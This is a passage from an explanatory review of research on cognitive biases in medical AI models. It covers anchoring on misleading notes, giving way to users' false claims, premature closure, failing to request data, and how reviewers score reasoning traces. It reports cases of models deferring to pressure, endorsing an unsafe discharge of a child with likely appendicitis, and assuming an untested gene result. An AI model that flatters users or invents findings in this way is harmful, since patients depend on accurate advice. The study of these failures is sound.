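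The expert's notes also made every model more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. Copying explains this less well, unless the expert's list had that diagnosis near the top. Lopez and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of copying from the notes' other effects. GPT-5 also copied the expert less at higher reasoning settings, so its greater independence did not depend on the notes being wrong.

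Copying a misleading next step matters more when the step is dangerous. Doctors rated 246 of the misleading steps as harmful, on a World Health Organization scale from mild harm to death. The table shows the share of these 246 that the models recommended after reading the notes.

| Potential harm | All settings, at least once in 20 runs | All settings, in over half the runs | GPT-4o, at least once | GPT-5 (high), at least once | Gemini 3 Pro (high), at least once |
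|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated the more dangerous steps less often, but GPT-4o hardly distinguished between mild and severe harm. The percentages in the bottom row are the least certain because they are based on only 27 steps.

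These figures overstate the influence of the notes, because a model may propose a harmful step without seeing it there. Lopez and colleagues therefore also measured how much the notes increased each model's overlap with the harmful steps. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap grew by at most about half a percentage point, so nearly all the harmful steps it recommended did not come from the notes. GPT-4o's overlap grew by 34.2 points. GPT-5's grew by 15.5 points without reasoning and by 4.5 to 6.5 with it, but across the other model families more reasoning did not consistently reduce the copying of harmful steps.

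### Reasoning models on BiasMedQA

The 2025 preprint *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reached a more negative conclusion. It compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B with their reasoning versions on BiasMedQA, the exam questions with added bias prompts. The reasoning versions were much more accurate overall, with odds of a correct answer 4.0 times as high for Llama and 3.6 times as high for Qwen3. But reasoning did not consistently protect either model from the bias prompts, and it made Llama more vulnerable to some of them. The odds ratios were 0.6 for frequency bias (favouring a diagnosis because it is common) and 0.5 for recency bias (favouring one because of a recent case).

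The reasoning version can be "more vulnerable" to bias and still be more accurate. The two smaller odds ratios appear to measure how much the bias prompt reduced the advantage of reasoning. If so, recency bias reduces that advantage from 4.0 to about 2.0, which still favours the reasoning version.

An invented example shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose the ordinary model scores 80% on plain questions (odds of 4:1) and 67% with the recency prompt (2:1), so the prompt halves its odds. The reasoning version scores 94% on plain questions (16:1). If it is twice as vulnerable, the prompt quarters its odds to 4:1, or 80%. The ordinary model loses 13 percentage points and the reasoning version loses 14, so they would look almost equally easy to mislead if losses were measured in points, as Lopez and colleagues measured them.

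The scale does not account for GPT-5's improvement. The misleading notes cut its odds of including the correct diagnosis by about 40% without reasoning, and by at most about 25% with more reasoning. But the preprint and the hospital cases also differ in the models they tested and in how they misled them. BiasMedQA's prompts push towards a particular kind of wrong answer, while the misleading notes left out the right one. Llama's reasoning version may also have learned a weaker kind of reasoning than GPT-5's.

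### Anchors that carry no information

In all these tests the suggestion could count as evidence, so some deference might be sound. *An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in 40 of the 100 general questions in its SynAnchors set by including an irrelevant number. A model might be told that a slot machine stopped on 114, then have to estimate a pelican's weight. In the other 60, the model first had to judge whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, which it could reasonably take as a hint.

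The two reasoning models showed a clear anchoring effect on the fewest questions overall, 22% for Qwen3 235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, showed one on 27%, and small models on up to about 60%. The gap between the reasoning models and GPT-4o is too small to credit to reasoning, given how much else differs between them. On the irrelevant numbers alone, Qwen3 had the lowest rate at 5%, followed by GPT-4o at 13% and DeepSeek-R1 at 15%.

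### What happens in the traces

Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, are the main proponents of the idea that a model can use its reasoning trace to elaborate a wrong suggestion. They edited exam questions to include a sentence in which the user proposed a wrong answer, sometimes after claiming to be a medical expert. They report that the thinking versions of Qwen3 often used their traces to rationalise the supposed expert's answer, and that these models' performance fell sharply.

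The paper's results don't support this. Its detailed results list identical scores for the thinking models with and without the claim of expertise, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse caused by that claim. The smallest thinking model gave way to the plain suggestion more often than its ordinary counterpart (26% against 19%, adjusted for random changes), but the two larger ones gave way slightly less often than theirs. When Christophe and colleagues moved the claim of expertise from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the thinking models lost almost no accuracy. If long traces tend to elaborate whatever an expert proposes, moving the claim should not make so much difference.

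*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) has far more data, from 1.2 million trials on five models. A user made a false medical claim, either in the opening question or after the model had answered correctly. When the claim followed a correct answer, the models that abandoned that answer least and most often were both reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 0.4% of trials, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, did so in 14.1%. The two ordinary models fell in between, at 8.6% and 9.5%.

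Ping and colleagues also found that reasoning traces in which the model reconsidered its own earlier answer were strongly associated with accepting the user's false claim. This counts against the idea that longer reasoning helps, since a careful doctor should reconsider. But reconsidering may not be the cause, because a model that is already unsure has more reason to look back. Other traces fit the idea better. When the user supported the false claim with invented sources after the model had answered, the models spent more of their reasoning on checking the evidence and accepted the claim less often than when the user offered no sources (5.7% of trials with several sources, compared with 8.7% with none). When the same sources appeared in the opening question, they made the models accept the claim more often.

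The kind of suggestion may also determine when it takes effect. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracked how likely a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 was to give the wrong answer at each point in its trace. Among traces that ended in that answer, the probability reached 50% about a third of the way through with misleading evidence, and about 70% of the way through with a suggested answer. With misleading evidence, the model seems to form an idea early and elaborate on it for the rest of the trace. The later shift with a suggested answer is harder to interpret, because the analysis had no matching traces without a suggestion, and a model may settle on an answer late anyway.

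Extra reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first idea. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam, three times in each of two modes. Instant mode, which reasons little, got 94.8% right, and Thinking mode got 97.2%. But on one question about how a drug disturbs the body's salts, Thinking mode found the correct mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and looked for a more complicated one. It answered that question correctly in one of three attempts, compared with two of three for Instant mode.

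Diyasena and colleagues used questions that contained no misleading suggestions, but they did classify the errors in the responses. They found premature closure only in Instant mode (three responses, all to the same question) and anchoring only in Thinking mode (one response). These are too few cases to show that the two modes tend to make different kinds of error.

### When resistance becomes failure to update

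A model can also avoid being misled by never changing its answer. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios, each in versions designed to reveal a bias. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible. The study measured inflexibility with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every run gives the same answer and rises as answers vary. Four biases, including hindsight bias, persisted across the models. In all ten scenarios, the models' answers differed significantly from those of 2,507 practising physicians.

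An inflexible model can appear to reason well. GPT-4's advice in Wang and Redelmeier's lung cancer vignette depended on the wording, but a model that recommended surgery every time would have shown no bias. A doctor would want that consistency when one option is plainly right, but not when the choice depends on the patient and physicians themselves disagree. Low entropy in a model's answers doesn't necessarily mean that it ignores evidence, since it can give the same answer on every run of a case and a different one when the facts change.

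Lopez and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment. Each model chose a final diagnosis from its own list, and a simulated clinician then disagreed. The clinician gave reasons for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Accepts a correct challenge | Accepts a wrong challenge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
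| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |

GPT-4o accepted almost any challenge, right or wrong. With more reasoning, GPT-5 resisted 93.8% of the wrong challenges instead of 54.3%, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct ones. The gap between the percentages of correct and wrong challenges a model accepts would be 100 points for an ideal model. Reasoning halved this gap for GPT-5 and cut it by more than two-thirds for Qwen3. The models became harder to persuade, but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

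Case selection may explain part of this, because the errors that remain after long reasoning are probably in harder cases, where the model has already considered the correct diagnosis and rejected it. Not every model became firmer with longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 33.9% of the wrong challenges without extended reasoning and about 43% with its two largest reasoning budgets.

Whether the firmer GPT-5 is safer depends on who tends to be right when doctor and model disagree. Suppose that one of them always is, and that the doctor is right in a share *q* of disagreements. The final answer is then correct at these rates:

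no reasoning: 0.864*q* + 0.543(1 − *q*)

more reasoning: 0.263*q* + 0.938(1 − *q*)

The two versions give the same number of correct answers when *q*, the share of disagreements in which the doctor is right, is about 0.4. Above that, the version that gives way more easily gives more correct answers. A specialist questioning a model about a familiar disease seems likely to be right more than 40% of the time, but a tired junior doctor or a patient with a theory may not be.

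Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, found a similar trade-off when they trained models to resist pressure. They first tested nine models under three rounds of pressure, such as disagreement from a "Chief of Medicine". DeepSeek-R1 kept at least 86% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the comparison without a reasoning trace, kept no more than 65%. Xiao and colleagues attribute R1's result to its reasoning. But training a small Llama model on R1's correct reasoning raised the share of correct answers it kept only from 1.6% to 6.4%. Training that included examples of R1 holding firm under pressure raised it to 99.8%. In a separate test, a model with this training accepted valid corrective evidence in only 60% of the cases where it had been wrong. A model trained by a rival method accepted it in 98% but was far easier to talk out of a correct answer.

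How far a model changes its answer should depend on what the user offers. A repeated objection contains almost no information, a reasoned argument from a doctor contains some, and a new test result may contain a great deal. Models do respond to new clinical facts. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) revealed the facts of each case gradually, and models switched from a wrong answer to a right one at up to 10.6 times the rate that they switched from right to wrong.

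### Newer models

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, late 2026) tested how seven models respond to a suggestion when they reason little or not at all. Each model was given the same wrong diagnosis, attributed to either experienced clinicians or untrained neighbours. When it was attributed to the clinicians, every model became less accurate, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. GPT-5-mini, the best known of the seven, ran at its minimal reasoning setting.

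*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with their thinking modes off. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any clinical facts. When that diagnosis was close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The models changed their leading diagnosis more often, in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations respectively, usually to one that neither they nor the patient had put first. This is instability under pressure more than anchoring on the patient's theory, and a test that counted only adoptions would miss most of these changes.

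The order of findings still affects at least one recent model. *CLIMB* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on consultations with patients who had two equally serious conditions. The model identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one diagnosis.

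## Answering before enough information has been gathered

Most of the tests described so far gave a model the facts of a case and examined how it weighed them. Such tests can reveal anchoring, but they are poor at revealing premature closure, because a model that already has the facts cannot stop looking for them too early. A vignette of the breathless man would mention his swollen calf, whereas in an emergency department somebody has to look at his legs or ask about them.

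Another weakness of most medical benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) is that one of the options is always right, so a model loses nothing by answering without checking whether it has enough information. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that this kind of right-or-wrong scoring systematically rewards guessing.

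### When the model has to ask

In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models are at diagnosis when they have to gather the facts themselves. They turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, or request examinations and tests. It decides when to commit to a diagnosis, up to a limit of 50 turns. For comparison, each model also diagnosed the same cases from the complete record.

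Every model was less accurate when it had to ask for information than when it was given the full record. The cases were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. Ravenda and colleagues attribute it largely to poorly targeted questions. Some of the drop may also occur because the cases are published, and a model that read one in training would recognise it more easily from the full record than from a one-sentence referral. *DiagTrace* (2026) uses a different method to isolate the skill of asking. It tells the model the correct diagnosis and tests whether the model can request the findings that support it.

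A model can also reach the right diagnosis without completing the steps a consultation requires. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models, including some of the newest, on 333 simulated consultations. Clinicians wrote the consultations and listed the questions the model must ask in each and the actions it must take, such as ordering a test or looking up a record.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions taken | Essential questions asked | Passed on everything |
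|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |

In many of these consultations, the model settled on a diagnosis before doing all the work the clinicians thought necessary. Because the diagnosis happened to be right, the model would have received full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

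The low figures for required actions understate how often models take each action, because missing a single one counts as failure. The median case has five required actions, and a model that independently took each of them 85% of the time would take all five in only 44% of cases. The step limit doesn't explain much of the shortfall. Removing the standard 32-step limit for 50 of the cases raised the overall pass rate from 34% to 38% (two cases) for Claude Opus 5 and from 28% to 36% (four cases) for GPT-6 Astra.

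### Questions with no right answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US licensing examinations, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools, and deleted the correct option from half of them. They instructed the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate, without indicating which questions had been altered.

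They also gave the models two sets of open-ended questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. One was a selection of 861 ordinary questions, and the other was 191 adversarial queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, asked for more information, escalated or refused.

| Model | MedQA, answer removed | AfriMed-QA, answer removed | Ordinary open-ended questions | Adversarial queries |
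|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 68% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 82% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 73% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 53% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 74% | 45% | 91% |

Adding a safety instruction lowered all of these rates, but all five models still chose an answer to many of the unanswerable questions.

The multiple-choice rates are striking, but the format itself invites an answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure what the answer should be before it reads the options, and then doesn't find it there. Either the model is wrong or the question is faulty. If it assumes that one examination question in 100 is faulty, the odds are:

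model wrong : question faulty = (0.10 × 0.99) : (0.90 × 0.01) = 11 : 1

The sensible response is then to pick the best of the remaining options, as most students would. (For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the model's preferred answer, if wrong, would not be among the options.) If the model's estimate is that one question in ten is faulty, the odds for and against abstaining are even. With the true figure of one in two, the odds would be 9:1 in favour of abstaining. The permission to abstain is a hint that some questions may be faulty, but not of how many.

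These questions also fit the definition of premature closure poorly. The vignette still contains all the facts about the patient, and no further question or medical test would restore the missing answer option. The questions measure whether a model will reject every answer offered, which is a useful skill but a different one from noticing that a necessary step, such as examining the patient's legs, has not been done.

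The multiple-choice results also don't predict how a model responds in open text. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an answer to the faulty questions most often, yet it had the lowest rate on the adversarial queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the faulty questions but second worst on the ordinary open-ended ones.

### Missing context, with and without signs of danger

The open-ended questions are closer to a real consultation. Physicians had marked 361 of the 861 as lacking context. Nothing suggested danger in 181 of these, and the five models closed prematurely on 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of them. On the 180 that might be urgent, the models did so 5% to 36% of the time. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of risk but are poor at noticing that information is missing.

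Signs of danger often emerge only when somebody asks about them. If the breathless man wrote that his heart failure was playing up and asked about an extra water tablet, his message might not look urgent, and he would mention his calf only if asked.

However, the two ranges measure different behaviour. A model failed on a question without signs of danger if it answered without seeking clarification, and on a possibly urgent one if it gave advice without appropriate escalation. A model could pass on the urgent questions by telling every patient to go to hospital, without asking anything, so the contrast doesn't show that models ask more questions when they detect danger.

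The models were also told to give a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which pushed them towards answering. Some of the answers that counted as premature closure were fairly cautious. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors with no other context, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up. It should probably have asked about medicines and alcohol, but it listed many possible causes rather than settling on one.

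GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers, and both were also among the five models tested. The published rates come from GPT-5.4's judgments, which gave GPT-5.4 itself the lowest rate on the ordinary questions. The two judges agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the high rates are unlikely to depend on which model judged, but small differences between models may.

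### Sending a child home with appendicitis

One adversarial query describes a five-year-old who has had sharp pain in the lower right abdomen for three days, with fever and nausea. Three bedside tests for an inflamed appendix are positive: Rovsing's sign, in which pressing on the left side of the abdomen causes pain on the right, and the psoas and obturator signs, in which moving the hip causes pain. The query ends with an instruction to write discharge notes for a plan of oral antibiotics and a follow-up visit in the morning.

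These findings strongly suggest appendicitis, and the child needs admission and assessment by a surgeon. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to write the notes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 pointed out the risk but went along with the plan. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

A model that names appendicitis but accepts the user's plan has settled too early on a plan, not on a diagnosis. The plan would be safe only if somebody had ruled out appendicitis, and nobody has. But the user dictated the plan, so instruction-following explains the result at least as well as a failure to look for more information. The query already contained enough facts to justify refusing, so asking more questions would not have helped. ChatGPT Health made a similar error without any such instruction when it identified early ketoacidosis but advised an appointment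 within two days.

### Fewer requests in the last round

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* examined more directly when models stop gathering information, by recording what they requested. Its test, OncoRounds (July 2026), has 20 difficult blood cancer cases, which a haematologist wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen them. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, the first investigations in hospital, and a final round when genetic and other specialised results become available. At each turn, the model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis and treatment plan for that round.

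| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Fully correct diagnoses | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

In the last round, the 32 models left about three-quarters of the available data unexamined, including genetic results that determine the treatment. The share of data a model obtained correlated with its overall accuracy (R = 0.69), and the paper calls this share the strongest predictor of accuracy.

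A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation between models, and it doesn't show that asking for more would have made a given model more accurate. Better models may be better at both requesting data and interpreting it. Making many requests isn't enough for high accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B made 4.1 requests per round, nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4.3, but scored 40.2% overall, the lowest of all the models, compared with 64.8% for Claude.

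Some models may also have stopped requesting data because the last round asked for a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan, which they took to rule out further requests. In a summary of its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it could still request genetic results, questioned whether the option was a trap, and concluded, "So it seems I can't request. I must solve." GLM 4.7 interpreted the wording similarly. Other models may have stopped after unsuccessful requests, since about two in five requests over the whole test returned no new data because the item was not yet available or the software did not accept the request. The wording of the task probably caused part of the fall from 57% to 26%.

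### Whether the models anchored

The paper also concludes that the models anchored on their early diagnoses. It bases this on 630 runs in which a model completed all three rounds of a case.

| Diagnosis in round 1 | Runs | Correct in round 3 | Partly correct or wrong in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 307 | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Partly correct or wrong | 323 | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |
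| All | 630 | 262 (41.6%) | 368 (58.4%) |

Wrong diagnoses persisted in 65.6% of the runs that began with one, and correct diagnoses in 49.2%. The ratio is about 1.3, not nearly two as the paper claims, and even that is weak evidence of anchoring. By round 3, 58.4% of all diagnoses were less than fully correct. If the first diagnosis had no influence, 58.4% of the runs that began badly would still end badly, and 41.6% of the runs that began well would end well. The observed figures are only about 7 and 8 points higher, respectively.

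Anchoring could produce those extra points, but so could hard cases or weak models. A case that is hard in round 1 will often be hard in round 3, and a weak model will tend to do badly in both. The counts also don't show whether a model kept the same diagnosis. A model that replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one, or improved from wrong to partly correct, still counts as having stayed "incorrect".

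The standard for a correct answer also rose between rounds. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a disorder of the bone marrow, was correct in round 1. By round 3, the correct answer was a relapsed or treatment-resistant acute myeloid leukaemia with myelodysplasia-related changes, a complex set of chromosome abnormalities and an adverse risk rating. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 no longer received full marks. Several had correctly changed the diagnosis to leukaemia but left out part of the classification. They were counted as deteriorating even though they had revised their first idea instead of anchoring on it. Three cases of this sort account for 70 of the 156 deteriorations. In another case, where the early and late answers were nearly the same, all 30 models that began correctly stayed correct.

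A further problem is that the models' reasoning traces, which the paper also scored for quality, refer to grades from earlier rounds. Qwen3 Next 80B kept its previous diagnosis after citing its "partly correct" grade as a sign that it was on the right track. The diagnosis was wrong, but keeping an answer that an examiner has partly approved differs from ignoring new evidence.

The paper acknowledges that most of the deterioration came from a failure to refine the diagnosis, and argues that models anchored on their initial level of detail. Premature closure describes this better, because a model that never requests the genetic results cannot give the genetic subtype, even if it readily revises its answers. To test for anchoring, researchers could give a model all the data from the three rounds at once, with no earlier diagnosis or grade in the conversation, and compare its answer with the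 one it reached step by step.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model may answer too soon because it is overconfident, or it may answer despite low confidence. Hu and colleagues use premature closure to illustrate the difference. They describe confidence in terms of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence are right. Whether to answer, ask, abstain or escalate is a separate decision, and a model can choose badly even when it is well calibrated.

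In the case of the breathless man, the probability of a clot is 11% based on the triage note alone, and testing is worthwhile above 1.8%. Suppose one model overconfidently estimates the probability at 1% and advises an extra water tablet. Its rule for stopping is sound, but its estimate is wrong. Another model reports the correct estimate of 11% but gives the same advice. Better calibration would change the first model's advice but not the second's.

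The remedy for overconfidence is to bring the model's estimates into line with how often it is right. Developers can do this during training, or afterwards by comparing its stated confidence with the outcomes on a separate set of cases and correcting for the difference. A model that answers despite low confidence needs different incentives. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* marks. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile only when:

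*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

Ordinary benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 marks, a right one gains 1 and an abstention scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A hospital could also enforce a threshold outside the model, with software that escalates any case in which the model's confidence is too low. But this works only if the confidence is accurate, since an overconfident model would pass the check in the cases where it is most dangerous.

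The published rates of premature closure don't show whether models are more often overconfident or more often answer despite low confidence. Handler and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence on every multiple-choice question, which could have shown which fault was more common on that test, but they don't report the figures. If a model chose an option when none was right, 95% confidence would show that it was overconfident, while 30% confidence would suggest that its mistake was answering at all.

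Individual cases suggest that the decision is at least sometimes to blame. In the last round of OncoRounds, the small model GPT-OSS 20B was treating a woman with lymphoma. In its trace, the model wrote that it needed a test for certain gene rearrangements and that a positive result would call for more intensive treatment. It then assumed a negative result and recommended the standard treatment, although it could have requested the test. The patient did have the rearrangements. The models that named appendicitis and still wrote the discharge notes also had the relevant knowledge and did not act on it.

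However, answering with low confidence can be the right choice. In a *KlinikeBench* case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, GPT-6 Astra chose to record a specific diagnosis despite expressing low confidence in it. The diagnosis was correct, and the model had asked all the essential questions, taken the required actions and recommended admission. A small Qwen3 model that Fang and colleagues trained on such consultations expressed high confidence in a vaguer diagnosis, which it recorded only when it ran out of steps.

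Hu and colleagues propose testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without, and recording both the model's confidence and its decision. Neither remedy would teach a model which question to ask, which is where Ravenda and colleagues found much of the loss. A well-calibrated and cautious model might send the breathless man to hospital without ever asking about his legs. He would be safe, but the model would also send so many other patients that the hospital might soon stop using it.

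## Errors that reviewers find in written reasoning

When GPT-OSS 20B assumed the result of a gene test it could have requested, the mistake was visible in its reasoning trace, and a haematologist reading the trace could have stopped the treatment plan. Several research groups have read traces systematically to find out how common such errors are and what kinds occur. Their results depend on what they count as an error and on whether two readers would classify the same error the same way.

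### How reviewers annotate a trace

A reviewer usually goes through the trace step by step and looks for the first step that the patient's facts and sound medical knowledge do not support. An invented trace for the breathless man might read:

1. The patient has known heart failure and is short of breath.
2. The triage nurse recorded heart failure.
3. His left calf is swollen and tender, which fits fluid retention from heart failure.
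4. A pulmonary embolism is therefore unlikely.
5. He can go home with a higher dose of his water tablet.

Step 3 is the first invalid step, because fluid retention from heart failure usually swells both legs and would not explain one tender calf. Steps 4 and 5 are also wrong, but they follow from step 3, so the reviewer counts one error.

The reviewer then categorizes the error, which is harder. The error in step 3 could be anchoring on the triage note, confirmation bias (explaining away a contrary finding) or a factual mistake about how heart failure affects the legs. Research teams therefore write a rubric of definitions and examples that reviewers use to choose a label.

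A second reviewer annotates the same traces independently, and the team calculates kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters when most traces contain no error. Two reviewers who each marked 23% of traces as faulty at random would agree on about 65% of them (0.77² + 0.23²). To reach a kappa of 0.88, they would have to agree on about 96%.

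### GPT-4 on real cancer notes

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) applied this method to GPT-4's answers to questions about real patients' records. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. It is not a reasoning model, so the traces were prompted chains of thought.

Two annotators developed the categories on 150 responses, refining them until the last 25 produced nothing new. The team then applied the finished rubric to 600 responses in which GPT-4 extracted information from 40 notes on patients with breast or pancreatic cancer. To test the categories on harder tasks, including treatment recommendations, the team used a further 822 responses about 24 notes on prostate cancer, after removing the doctor's own assessment and plan from those notes.

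Overall, GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of responses. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.85 to 0.89. In the 600 extraction responses, confirmation bias was the most common detailed category (25.2% of errors), ahead of factual errors (21.9%). Anchoring and premature closure each accounted for less than 10%. In the prostate cancer notes, both were most common when GPT-4 had to make a recommendation.

The paper's discussion reports errors "linked to cognitive biases" in 19.7% of responses, which is 85.4% of the 23.1% that had any reasoning error. This figure overstates the role of bias because it includes factual mistakes and confusion over the layout of the chart.

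Blinded clinicians also rated 487 of the recommendations. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored lower for their likely effect on the patient and departed more often from US cancer guidelines. Confirmation bias, anchoring and "stark omission" (ignoring information needed for the answer) were disproportionately common in the potentially harmful recommendations. Kenaston and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning could give early warning of unsafe advice.

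The link between the errors reviewers find in reasoning and bad recommendations is partly automatic, because a reviewer who knows the guideline will nearly always find an invalid step before a recommendation that contradicts it. To show that traces give early warning of bad recommendations, reviewers would have to mark the reasoning without seeing the recommendation, and their marks would have to predict which recommendations were bad.

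### The same names for different errors

The rubric's categories have familiar clinical names but do not closely match the clinical definitions. The table compares them with the *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023), a guide with one-line definitions from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency.

| Label | Clinical definition | What the GPT-4 rubric asks |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Fixating on an early finding and failing to adjust | Did the wrong step come from emphasis on a single piece of information? |
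| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it | Did the model reach an appropriate answer without sufficient evidence? |
| Confirmation bias | Looking for evidence that confirms the diagnosis instead of evidence against it | Did the model skip a check that the information suited the answer? |

Under the rubric, an anchoring error can be based on information that appears at any point. A trace that relied on the last blood test in the note and ignored everything before it would count as anchoring, although a clinician would call that the opposite mistake. The frequency of anchoring that Kenaston and colleagues report therefore cannot be compared with the order effects in the vignette experiments.

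Premature closure differs in another way, because a doctor who stops too early could have gathered more information, while GPT-4 had one note and one chance to answer. The label in this study marks evidence missing from the written argument, whether or not it was missing from the note. The label usefully covers appropriate but poorly supported answers, which a test of accuracy would miss.

The rubric's question about confirmation bias is closer to the clinical definition of premature closure, since both concern a failure to check. Some errors in GPT-4's most common category might therefore count as premature closure in a hospital's review. The paper's discussion uses confirmation bias in its usual sense, but the rubric's question does not require the reviewer to find contradictory evidence.

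### High marks and wrong diagnoses

A reviewer can look for the first error in a trace or score the whole trace for quality. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* did both for OncoRounds, the blood cancer test in which models request data over three rounds. For the quality score, it used R-IDEA, a rubric for the reasoning that trainee doctors write in admission notes. A trace can earn up to four points for its summary of the case and up to two each for its differential diagnosis, its explanation of the leading diagnosis and its discussion of alternatives. A total of six out of ten counts as high quality.

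Of 1,008 evaluations of the 17 models that showed full traces, 91.1% reached a score of six. Only 8.8% contained a labelled error, most often search satisficing, premature closure or anchoring. Yet across all 32 models and all three rounds, only 45% of diagnoses were fully correct. If the 17 models were about as accurate as the full group, at least half of the traces that passed must have accompanied a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

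Much of this gap comes from the scoring rules. The list of errors left out incomplete work-ups, missed key findings and wrong diagnoses, because other parts of the test already measured them. In practice, premature closure often appears as one of the first two. The rules also judged each error on the information the model had at the time. This sensibly guards against hindsight, but it means a model could not lose marks for ignoring a genetic result it had never requested. A model that used only the breathless man's triage note, and correctly calculated an 11% chance of embolism, could score well even if its trace never mentioned his legs.

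Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that R-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. It was not designed to find such omissions. They report good agreement between people who used it on doctors' notes (an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). In OncoRounds, however, the marker was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the 17 models tested. An author checked 50 of the evaluations, but the paper gives no agreement figure for them. Claude models took three of the top four places for reasoning quality. The same three were among the four most accurate models in the whole test, so their high marks are not necessarily due to favouritism.

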